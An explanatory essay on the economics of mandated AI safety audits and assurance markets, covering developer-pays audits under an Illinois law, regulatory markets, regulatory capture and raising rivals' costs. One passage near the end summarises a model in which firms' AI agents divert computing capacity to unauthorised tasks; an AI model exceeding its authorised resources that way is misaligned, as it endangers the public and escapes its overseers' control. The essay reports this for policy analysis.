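# Mandated AI Safety Services: Revenue for AI Vendors, Commercial Interest and the Question of a Speculative Market

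## What a mandated safety service is and who is paid for it

A mandated safety service is an audit, test, monitoring tool or similar service that a rule requires someone to buy to reduce or reveal the risks of an AI system. Supporters of such rules argue that without them, AI companies spend too little on safety because other people bear most of the damage when something goes wrong. They also argue that the rules can build a profitable industry. Critics answer that the rules may enrich the sellers without making AI safer, and that the size of the expected industry is a guess.

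The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor examines the developer's internal documents, judges whether the developer has complied with the law and writes a report. The developer then publishes a redacted copy and sends one to the state.

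In this arrangement, called developer-pays, the inspected company chooses and pays its own inspector. The Illinois law bars fees that depend on what the auditor finds, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to please the developer. The alternative is pooled funding, in which a common fund pays the inspectors and no inspected company controls their income. Illinois has no such fund for auditors, though it does something similar for the state's own costs. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, note that the state agency may charge fees and divide them among the large developers.

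### The services and their sellers

"AI vendor" covers the two groups that take part in these transactions. AI developers build AI models. Laws usually use computing power and revenue to single out the frontier developers, who build the most advanced general-purpose models. Assurance providers are companies and non-profits that test, audit or certify AI systems or sell tools for doing so.

The word "assurance" comes from accounting and engineering. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, a discussion paper from two research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, follow the British government in using it for the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The services on sale include the following:

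- Audit: an examination of an AI system, or of the policies and processes around it. An auditor might check whether a developer followed its own published safety procedures before it released a model.
- Testing: an attempt to find out what a system can do, or what people can make it do. In red teaming, testers play the attacker and try to draw harmful output from the system.
- Monitoring tools: software that keeps watch on a system or a company over time. A compliance dashboard collects data from a business as it works and automatically writes a report on whether the business is meeting, say, the EU's AI Act.
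- Security work: protection against theft and tampering. A developer might hire specialists to guard the weights of an unreleased model, the numbers that determine how it behaves.
- Certification: a formal finding that a company or product meets a published standard. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced that its system for managing AI risks had earned a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI governance.

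One firm often sells several of these services. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, sorts vendors' offerings into policy and compliance, technical assessment, auditing, and consulting in its *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (2026), and notes that many vendors work in more than one category. This overlap matters when a rule requires independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications and disclose conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, an established seller of accredited AI assurance that would probably gain if the rules shut out less qualified competitors, but the point about conflicts is still valid.

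Groves and colleagues call assurance first-party when a company checks itself, second-party when the reviewer has a contract with the company, and third-party when the reviewer has no such contract. They concede that people often call both kinds of outside review an independent audit. By these definitions the Illinois auditor is a second party, although the statute uses the term "third party" throughout. The evaluator METR is closer to a third party. It relies mainly on donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free model access that they provide. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Leading developers can therefore use a safety service without any developer paying a fee for it.

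### How a requirement becomes revenue

Assurance providers gain simply by selling more assurance. Their customers are AI developers and the far more numerous businesses that use AI without building it, such as a bank that wants its lending software checked for bias. In CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), the accounting body and its American counterpart, the AICPA, present their members as well placed to sell AI assurance and point to the accounting firm PwC as one already doing so. The AICPA has since joined with AIUC, which runs a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Desai describes their combined offering, which pairs an accountant's examination of a company's controls over data with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Because the tests are repeated, each customer is worth more to the seller than one who buys a single report.

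Developers can earn money by selling safety products, such as a filter or monitoring model licensed to the businesses that build on their systems, or by selling more AI because customers trust it more. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting and advisory firms, had Schellman certify its agents under AIUC-1 and told customers that the certificate gave them outside assurance about the agents working beside their staff. The company's announcement is evidence of what it thinks its customers want to hear, not of extra sales. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) makes the same argument for a whole economy, saying that assurance raises confidence, which leads more businesses to adopt AI.

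A safety requirement can bring income to one "AI company" and impose a cost on another. In the Illinois case, the developer pays the audit fee and the auditor receives it. The developer profits only if the audit attracts enough additional customers, which is less likely when the audit is compulsory. A company that volunteers for a certificate can use it to distinguish itself from rivals that have none. When the law requires every large developer to be audited, an audit no longer distinguishes one from another, so any gain has to come from people buying more AI overall or from customers leaving smaller developers that the law exempts.

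### How strongly a requirement binds

Requirements differ in what happens to a company that ignores them, and a legal duty is the strongest kind. A large developer that skips the Illinois audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation, according to Levi and colleagues. Similar audit duties already exist outside frontier AI. The law firm Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois rule with the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and with a South Carolina law on the design of online services for children. A legal duty can also restrict which seller a company uses. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), describes a draft federal bill under which the US government would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that assess AI systems. Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO, so only licensed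 organizations could compete for the work.

A condition of government purchase is weaker, since a company can avoid it by giving up the sale. An agency might buy chatbots only from developers who hold a particular certificate. Groves and colleagues regard purchasing rules as a useful policy tool. One advantage is that these rules reach the businesses and public bodies that deploy AI as well as the companies that build it. Such a condition matters more to developers that sell more to the state.

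A legal advantage for those who comply is weaker still. One example is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill whose name differs from the audit law's by one word. As introduced in February 2026, it would free a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that its model caused, provided that the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer's own staff can write both documents, so the advantage could be worth a great deal to developers without bringing assurance providers any revenue.

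The weakest kind is a voluntary pledge. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A pledge does not guarantee the seller repeat business, but it can produce sales sooner than a law can. The six companies' deadline falls a full year before the Illinois audit duty begins.

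### Four terms from economics

Both sides of the dispute rely on a few ideas from economics, and each has a plain application to AI.

An externality is an effect of a transaction on people who are not part of it. The Illinois law concerns incidents in which a frontier model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Most victims of such an incident would be neither the developer nor its customers, so the price of the model may not reflect the danger to them.

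Information asymmetry means that one party to a deal knows more than the other about what is on sale. A developer knows how its model performed in internal tests, while a customer generally knows only what the developer chooses to publish. An audit is supposed to narrow this gap, but the auditor also starts out knowing less than the developer. The UK government lists poor access to information as a barrier to auditing, since audited companies may withhold material for commercial reasons. Illinois gives auditors a right to whatever material they reasonably need, but lets developers require them to read it on site and take no copies.

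A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. Car repair is a familiar example, and the quality of a safety audit is even harder to judge. If a developer passes its audit and no disaster follows, the audit may have been thorough, or it may have missed a serious fault that has not yet caused harm. Price and reputation are weak guides to quality, because a careless auditor's clients can go years without learning that their audits were poor.

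Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation towards an industry's interests and away from the public's, with or without bribery. Assurance providers might press for more frequent audits than the risk justifies, and large developers might welcome a rule that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Desai, from the sellers' side, warns that the expense of assurance can keep small firms from taking part.

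### When a market is speculative

A speculative market, in the sense used here, is one whose expected revenue rests mainly on rules not yet in force or on services that nobody has yet shown to work. Three questions help to decide whether the description fits:

1. Is the demand fixed in law, or would buyers pay anyway?
2. Can competent sellers supply the service?
3. Does the service reduce harm?

Either a binding law or a willing buyer is enough to show demand, and there is some evidence of both. Anthropic obtained its ISO certificate in January 2025, well before Illinois passed its audit law. The 15 practitioners and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed named both regulation and market forces as drivers of the field, but the group is small and many of them work in the field whose prospects they were describing. The Illinois audit duty doesn't start until 2028, so income from it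 is still an expectation. Forecasts also depend on other assumptions. The UK government's projection of an £18.8 billion domestic industry by 2035, for example, assumes that the barriers to wider use of AI will fall.

The supply of competent sellers is in more doubt. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, says that the auditing profession the statute calls for does not exist. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* is more hopeful and treats the delay until 2028 as about a year and a half to build one. Britain's AI assurance sector already employs an estimated 12,500 people, yet the UK government calls the quality of what they sell "currently unclear" and says that providers struggle to find staff who combine knowledge of machine learning, law and technical standards. The interviewees in *Going pro?* agreed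 that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how, and how far, to apply each in practice.

Whether the services reduce harm is the hardest of the three questions to answer. The UK government cites an estimate by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The estimate does not show that anyone was hurt, but it is a poor sign for products that people buy to lower risk. The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the law, but much of what the law requires is that the developer follow a safety framework it wrote itself. A company with a lax framework could follow it faithfully and get a clean report. Even if an auditor finds a dangerous flaw, the audit prevents harm only if someone then repairs the model, restricts it or delays its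 release, and that decision is usually the developer's.

Whether a safety service is useful and whether it earns its provider money are separate questions. METR's pilot assessments may well be useful, but the companies concerned pay no fees for them. A mandatory audit can guarantee auditors an income even if their work prevents no accidents. It also weakens one of the ordinary checks on a useless product, because customers who doubt the audit's value must still buy it.

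## Economic theory: why a requirement to buy safety can be worth its cost

The economic case for requiring AI developers to buy safety services rests on two claims. Developers bear only part of the harm their models may cause, and their customers cannot see how safe a model is. If both claims are true, developers will buy less safety than the people at risk would want, and a rule that makes them buy more can be worth its cost.

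### Why developers buy too little safety

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model the first claim. One developer sells an algorithm to a population of N households. Leaving aside any harm to users, each licence is worth u to the household that buys it. Each licence also does a small expected harm, e, to every household and to the developer, through effects such as political polarisation. The developer can charge u and suffers only its own share of the harm, so it releases the algorithm whenever u exceeds e. A planner acting for everyone would release it only when u exceeds (N + 1) × e.

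The two tests give very different thresholds in a large population. Suppose a licence is worth $100 and there are a million people, including the developer. The developer will release the algorithm as long as each licence costs each person less than $100, but society is better off without the algorithm once that cost exceeds a hundredth of a cent.

Real harms are often harder to trace to a developer than this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Competition adds to the problem, since a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends the argument to businesses that deploy AI agents without verifying them, because these businesses keep the gains while the public bears the risk.

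Some harm falls on the firms that use AI rather than on outsiders, which gives those firms their own reason to pay for safety. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, for example, the agency's reputation suffers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build on it. It finds that the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The provider, however, may invest too little, because its safety training benefits every firm that uses the model but it recovers only part of that benefit in access fees. This shortfall can arise even though the analysis favours the market by covering everyday errors and leaving out catastrophes.

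In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety raises investment but lowers profits, and a strict minimum could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak safety rule reduced investment instead. Tsoy does not find this effect and attributes it to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and competition.

The second claim is that developers know more than customers about how safe their models are. With a car or a medical device, researchers can narrow this gap by buying one and taking it apart. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that they cannot do this with the most advanced AI models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the likely result as adverse selection. A careless developer can make claims similar to a careful one's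 while spending less on safety work, and customers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay the careful one more. An audit that customers trusted would let them identify the careful developer and pay more for its product.

### A $4 million audit

Suppose an audit costs $4 million and cuts the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the developer $100 million and other people $1 billion. The developer's expected saving is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, so it declines to buy the audit. Society's expected saving is 1% of $1.1 billion, or $11 million, so a law requiring the audit produces an expected net gain to society of $7 million.

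Now suppose that the audit is less effective and cuts the chance of an accident by only 0.2 points.

| Cut in the chance of an accident | Developer's expected saving | Society's expected saving | Society's net result | Auditor's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $1m | $11m | gain of $7m | $4m |
| 0.2 points | $0.2m | $2.2m | loss of $1.8m | $4m |

The auditor earns the same $4 million in both cases, so revenue alone doesn't show how much the audit improves safety. On these figures, the audit is worth buying if it cuts risk by more than about 0.36 points, but the developer would buy it voluntarily only if it cut risk by more than 4 points. If the cut is between those two values, a requirement leads to a worthwhile audit that the developer would not otherwise buy.

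The calculation treats the whole fee as the cost of real work. If some of it is pure profit, that part only moves money from the developer to the auditor, so society's loss in the second row is smaller. A harder problem is that an audit is a credence good, so nobody directly observes how much it reduces risk.

An alternative is to make developers pay for all the harm they cause and let them decide what safety services to buy. A developer that expected to pay the full $1.1 billion would want the first audit without any law. Guerreiro and colleagues identify two reasons why this may fail. First, developers may be too optimistic. A developer that thinks accidents are unlikely might expect the audit to cut the risk by only 0.3 percentage points, which is worth $3.3 million to it even under full liability, so it declines. Second, a company can't pay more than it has. If this developer would go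 bankrupt after paying $300 million, the audit saves it at most $3 million, so it again declines.

Taxing developers in advance for expected harm has a different flaw. The right tax depends on each developer's private beliefs about the risk, and Guerreiro and colleagues show that developers would gain by pretending to be more pessimistic than they are.

Their preferred policy has two stages. If the uncertainty about harm is high enough, the regulator first requires a limited trial, which in their usage includes red teaming. The regulator then reviews the results and either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. In the model, this policy gives the best possible outcome, and it works even when developers are too optimistic or could not pay for the damage.

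The proof supports requiring a test when someone with the power to stop the release acts on the result, because that is what makes the test valuable in the model. The Illinois auditor cannot stop a release, so the proof does not apply to that audit. Guerreiro and colleagues also warn that dominant firms may shape the rules in their own favor and that high compliance costs could hold back innovation.

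### Steady demand and better methods

A requirement may also improve the services on sale. Suppose an assurance provider must spend $20 million to develop a good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and earns $1 million from each audit after paying its staff. It needs 20 audits to recover the investment. If two developers volunteer each year, that takes ten years, and the test will be obsolete long before then. If a law raises the number to ten a year, it takes two years, and investors might well fund the test.

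Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that society is investing billions in making AI more capable but very little in tools to govern it, and that governments are poorly suited to building such tools. To them, the main attraction of mandates is that a guaranteed market would draw in capital and engineers, including some from the AI developers' own safety teams. Non-profit evaluators could attract larger donations or become companies.

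They cite a precedent from finance. After the 2008 crisis, governments imposed many new reporting and testing duties on banks. The banks wanted to automate the work, and private firms met most of the demand with new software. This is good evidence that a rule can lead to new products, but weaker evidence about safety, because the software mostly automated compliance with existing legal duties.

The argument also needs enough buyers. If each of the six companies that made the White House pledge bought one audit a year, a single provider that won all six contracts would need more than three years to recover the $20 million in the example. Competition between providers would lengthen that time. Hadfield and Clark's answer is a global market in which the same private firm obtains licences from several governments. Work for the many businesses that deploy AI would also help, though a bank's lending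 software needs different tests from a frontier model.

### Regulatory markets

A plain audit mandate leaves open who decides what a good audit is. Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the regulatory market, is an attempt to settle this. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a buyer in such a market. They think that legislators can't write technical rules for AI fast enough, and that industry bodies should not be making what are really political choices about acceptable risk. Their solution is for government to choose the goal and for private firms to find the means. In their main example, the goal is to prevent people from using frontier models to create biological weapons:

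1. The government sets the outcome. It might demand high confidence that attackers using the best available methods cannot get a model's help in producing certain toxins. Elsewhere the outcome could be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. The government licenses private regulators. A group of experts judges whether each applicant's methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every frontier developer must hire a licensed private regulator and pay its fees. The developer chooses which one, and can switch.
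4. The private regulator tests the developer's models. It can also set technical requirements, monitor compliance and, if the government has authorised it, collect fines.
5. The government checks the private regulators' results and suspends or revokes the licence of any that fall short.

In this design, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency rather than quality, because every licensed firm has to meet the government's standard. Suppose one firm needs access to a model for six weeks to reach that standard and another needs two. Developers will prefer the second, and the first must improve its methods or lose business. The experts can also raise the standard as attackers improve, so every firm has to keep investing to keep its licence.

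So the quality of the system depends on how well the government can measure results. For self-driving cars this looks feasible, since accidents are common enough to count. Biological attacks are very rare, so the government learns almost nothing from a year without one about which private regulator is good at its job. That is why Hadfield and Clark rely on expert judgement instead in their example. If the experts can't tell a quick, thorough test from a quick, careless one, developers may choose the careless one because it is cheaper.

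Hadfield and Clark list several other conditions. There must be enough developers to support several private regulators, and developers must be able to switch regulators easily. Governments may have to limit the regulators' market shares and stop them from colluding. Governments also need their own technical staff and steady funding for oversight. Hadfield and Clark cite credit-rating agencies before 2008 and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings of what happens when oversight of private checkers is missing or underfunded.

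The main objection is that private regulators will compete on leniency. A developer would like a cheap inspection that finds nothing, and a firm that supplies one may win more contracts. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early version of Hadfield and Clark's proposal, says that governments must be able to punish regulators who skimp on their work to win business. It adds that watching five or ten private regulators is easier than watching a thousand AI companies, and that rivals have a reason to expose one another's cheating. But with so few regulators, revoking one licence could leave many developers without one, so a government might hesitate to do it.

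In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use game theory to examine the problem. In their model, a private regulator can invest in good detection and lose one unit, or detect nothing and break even. Without government intervention, private regulators choose to detect nothing. Paying them all a flat sum doesn't change that choice. If each receives three units, a regulator that invests in good detection ends up with two, while one that detects nothing keeps all three.

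A bounty for every unsafe developer that a regulator catches undermines itself, because developers in the model can see how good their regulator is. Under a good one they behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and earns no bounty. Regulators then lose their reason to invest, and developers can go back to behaving unsafely. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

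This partly answers the leniency objection. In the model, good private regulators can survive, but only if public money supplements the developers' fees and the government can discover for itself what a private regulator missed. The model also leaves out some of the pressure that worries critics, because its useless regulators do poor work to save money rather than to please a client. Researchers have looked for leniency meant to please clients in real inspection markets, such as vehicle testing.

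### Mandates and their alternatives

Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which outside experts with deep access to confidential information check a frontier developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They define four levels of assurance, ranging from the best of current practice to a level at which the auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer. Nobody can yet deliver the top two levels, so a law that required them would create demand that auditors couldn't currently meet.

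Their case for a direct mandate is that market pressure may be too weak, partly because prices leave out harm to others. Some frontier developers have few business customers to impress, and some may see a short-term advantage in skimping on safety. If auditing is voluntary, careless developers opt out and only the careful ones pay for it. A serious accident at a careless developer could damage public trust in the whole industry.

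They also caution that a mandate could burden developers without a matching gain in safety. Auditors need safety standards to audit against, and existing laws contain few substantive ones. Auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations specialising in frontier AI safety evaluation have only a few hundred full-time staff between them, and they warn that asking auditors for more than they can deliver encourages corner-cutting. In the $4 million example, a badly timed mandate could turn one-point audits into 0.2-point audits at the same price.

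Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence, and they want an official body to audit the auditors. They do not recommend a particular statutory mandate. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, and would probably gain from more auditing. Their caution about mandates is more persuasive because it runs against their interest.

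Government purchasing, insurance and checks by investors could all create demand for audits without a general mandate. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, make the broadest case for this approach. They argue that uncertainty about AI's risks puts businesses off, and they express it with a standard formula:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return on an investment, σ(X) measures how widely the return might vary, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose a bank expects to earn $10 million from an AI system, with a σ of $6 million and a λ of 0.5. The system is worth $7 million to the bank. If an audit reduced σ to $4 million, that value would rise to $8 million, so the bank should be willing to pay up to $1 million for the audit. No law is needed to create this demand. But the expected return covers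 only the bank's own earnings and omits harm to other people unless someone deliberately adds it. Tomei and colleagues accept that market forces alone cannot adequately protect society.

Each alternative leaves some developers or losses uncovered. Purchasing rules miss developers that sell nothing to government. Insurance can change behaviour, as when owners of commercial buildings installed new roofs to get lower premiums, and insurers have paid for product testing. But an insurer has reason to prevent losses only up to the policy limit, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI harms altogether. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of building frontier models.

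Investors similarly overlook their effect on a shared risk. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity to an unauthorised task. Diverting more capacity raises the probability of a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output. Each investor considers its own exposure to that loss but treats the probability as fixed, because one investor's decision barely changes it. Investors' combined decisions do change it, but nobody is charged for the increase.

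### Does safety sell without a rule?

The history of the seat belt is one test of how much customers will pay for safety when no law requires it. Arbel (2026) recounts in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956, as part of a safety campaign championed by the executive Robert McNamara. The campaign gave Ford no competitive edge, and Henry Ford II reportedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." In 1959, Volvo made the three-point belt standard and let its competitors use the design. Volvo later built one of the best-known brands in the industry. Federal law did not require seat belts in new American cars until 1968.

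Arbel takes Volvo's success as evidence that safety can sell. It apparently did for Volvo, but the example is less encouraging about the market as a whole. Volvo gave the design away, yet by Arbel's account three-point belts took decades to become a universal norm, and a federal law was passed in that time. The seat belt was also an easy product to sell, since drivers can see it and it protects the person who pays for it. Most customers can't see an audit that lowers the risk of a biological attack, and nearly all its benefit goes to strangers. Ford struggled to sell belts for $9, so an AI developer will probably find it harder to charge extra for such an audit.

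Arbel proposes rewards rather than a mandate for now, because American politics is hostile to new restrictions and nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent of the three-point seat belt is. Governments could give tax credits for safety research, as the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 did for research on rare diseases, and cut taxes for customers who choose certified AI systems. Developers with a strong safety record could get priority in government contracts, which would work as a market guarantee. Arbel also suggests a presidential medal and a public leaderboard for AI safety, because researchers and companies compete for prestige as well as money.

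The evidence for these measures is uneven. Arbel notes that workplaces in a voluntary American safety programme have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages, but safe workplaces are the most likely to join. The best-known difficulty with a research credit is telling safety work from ordinary work on model capabilities. Arbel replies that developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational. But a developer might not need an elaborate scheme, because it could relabel work it was going to do anyway and collect the credit. Arbel also concedes that rewards alone may not bring every company up to a high standard, and sees them as a way to develop standards that a later law could enforce.

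Rewards do have one advantage over a mandate because they let a developer refuse an audit that reduces its risk too little. Suppose the government pays slightly more than $3 million of the $4 million audit fee. The developer then pays just under $1 million, so it will buy an audit that cuts its risk by one point, which saves it $1 million, but not one that cuts it by 0.2 points, which saves it only $200,000. A mandate would make it buy both. The advantage disappears if the developer can't tell a good audit from a bad one, or wants the certificate more than the safety.

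## Economic theory: how such a requirement can enrich sellers without adding safety

Assurance providers earn their fees whether or not an audit makes AI safer. Large developers may also gain if the rule hurts their competitors or creates customers for their own safety products. Economists described most of the ways this can happen long before anyone proposed auditing AI.

### Why an industry might ask for regulation

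In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. An industry can seek to use the government's coercive power to get cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, price-fixing, or measures that hold back substitute products and promote complementary ones.

Stigler argued that industries often prefer barriers to competition over cash subsidies because they would have to share a subsidy with every new company that entered the business to collect it. Quotas on imported oil, for example, cost American consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the oil industry.

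An audit mandate that any auditor may fulfil resembles Stigler's cash subsidy, because high fees will attract new auditors who compete them down. Assurance providers can therefore be expected to prefer the draft federal bill, which requires a licence that is hard to get, to the Illinois law, which Bramwell notes requires no licence, certification or registration. Stigler made an exception for industries whose supply cannot grow quickly, since newcomers cannot dilute their gains. Frontier AI evaluation may be such an industry for a few years, because specialists are scarce.

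Some of Stigler's evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks and where rail journeys were longer, which meant that trucks threatened the railways less. Limits for four-wheel trucks were also looser where roads were better, as one would expect if legislators simply wanted to protect the roads. Together, the three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Industry pressure therefore mattered in this example, but it explained only part of the variation.

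Later writers have mostly kept Stigler's insight but softened his claim. A ProMarket essay marking the article's fiftieth anniversary lists five weaknesses, the first being that Stigler overclaims. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Sam Peltzman's milder version, in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. For example, established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe more easily than small innovators can, and many smaller banks closed after the American financial reforms of 2010 raised their compliance costs. Peltzman's version is more useful for AI because it allows for a mandate that both reduces risk and enriches particular companies.

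### Bootleggers and Baptists

Rules often have moral as well as commercial supporters. Yandle named this theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) after two groups that supported laws closing American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited when their competitors had to shut. Yandle arrived at the idea after reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s. He had expected businesses to oppose costly rules, but found that some were afraid he would get rid of them.

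In AI, the Baptists are people who fear a serious accident, and the bootleggers are companies that would profit from the rule. The same person can be both. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that someone who works on certifying AI audits thought widespread mandatory auditing would be the most straightforward way to professionalise the field. That may well be true, and mandatory auditing would presumably also bring that person work.

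Yandle thought that regulators' own interests lead them to prefer simple, uniform rules. American regulators made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, though a plant-wide target would have achieved the same reduction much more cheaply. An annual audit requirement is similarly easy to enforce. An official can check in minutes whether a developer has filed a report, but might need months to find out whether the audit lowered any risk.

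An alliance of this kind is weak evidence that a rule is bad. We cannot tell from the bootleggers' profits whether Sunday closing reduced drunkenness. The theory also fits many alliances. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle noted that scholars had used it to explain everything from antitrust law to the North American free trade agreement.

A sharper test is to find where the two groups' interests diverge. Baptists and bootleggers both wanted the bars closed, but only the Baptists wanted bootleggers arrested. With AI, safety advocates and audit providers can both support compulsory audits, but a provider that only wants fees has reason to resist government re-checks of its work and penalties for faults it misses. A careful provider might welcome these checks, since they would expose careless rivals.

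### Raising rivals' costs

A compliance cost that is the same for every company falls hardest on small ones. A $5 million annual bill would take 0.01% of a developer's revenue if that revenue is $50 billion, but 10% if it is $50 million. The larger developer might be glad to pay because the cost puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

Exempting small companies removes most of this difference. If the law applies only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, the smallest company it covers pays 1% of its revenue and larger ones pay a smaller share. That could still hurt a company with thin profits, since 1% of revenue is a fifth of profit at a 5% margin. The exemption also reduces safety if a small company builds a dangerous model.

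*A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) shows that a company gains from a rule that raises its own costs if the market price rises by more than its average cost. For example, suppose a rule adds $1 per subscription to a large developer's costs and $4 to those of its smaller rivals. If the price rises by $3, the large developer makes $2 more on every subscription it still sells.

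This depends on the rule raising the cost of serving an extra customer, because that is the cost that affects the price in their model. An annual audit costs the same however many customers the developer has. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a company can still profit from such a fixed cost if the cost drives out a competitor, even when both companies pay the same amount.

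The following example uses invented figures in a standard model of competition. Before fixed costs, a lone developer would earn $900 million, two developers would earn $400 million each, and three would earn $225 million each. Fixed costs are $240 million per company, so the market has room for two developers, and each makes a profit of $160 million. If a rule raises fixed costs to $400 million per company, two developers can no longer make a profit, so one leaves. The survivor then makes a profit of $500 million, more than three times what it made before. Its customers are worse off because they have lost the benefit of competition.

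Hviid and Olczak's result holds only if companies can avoid the cost by leaving the market and the company that pushed for the rule is certain to stay. It also helps if the first few competitors reduce each company's profits much more than later ones do, as in most standard models of competition.

The rule in the example costs each company $160 million, 32 times the $5 million audit bill, so an audit alone is unlikely to drive out a frontier developer. Krattenmaker and Salop, two law professors at Georgetown University, suggest asking first whether an action significantly raises competitors' costs, and then whether this lets the remaining companies raise prices. A $5 million audit would significantly raise costs for a start-up with $50 million in revenue, but not for a frontier developer. Losing the start-up would raise prices only if it had been keeping them down. A package of audits, security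 requirements and reporting duties could cost far more than one audit and would need its own calculation.

Puller describes how the appliance maker Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter energy rules to gain an advantage over less innovative rivals. The stricter rules could still have saved energy. Salop and colleagues accept that a rule can benefit consumers and enrich producers at once, but their model leaves out the possibility that the extra cost improves the product. A safety rule is supposed to improve the product, so we can use the model to help identify who profits from the rule, but not to judge whether the rule is worth having.

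### Captive buyers

Buyers who cannot legally refuse an audit are also in a weak position to resist a higher price. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, which is how strongly buyers react to a change in price. In the model of Salop and colleagues, when all suppliers respond to price in the same way, the effect of a rise in costs is:

rise in price = rise in cost ÷ (1 + elasticity of demand ÷ elasticity of supply)

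The formula was derived for products such as cars or electricity, but the logic also applies to required audits. If higher salaries add $1 million to the cost of an audit and the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1, the price rises by $500,000. If buyers have no choice but to buy the audit, the elasticity of demand is zero and the price rises by the full $1 million.

Passing on a cost enriches a seller only if the seller has scarce skills or little competition, and the first Illinois auditors may have both. Bramwell points out that the large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against written rules but have not yet built expertise in frontier models into their methods. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but they test models rather than certify compliance, and many have research relationships with developers that the law forbids an auditor to have.

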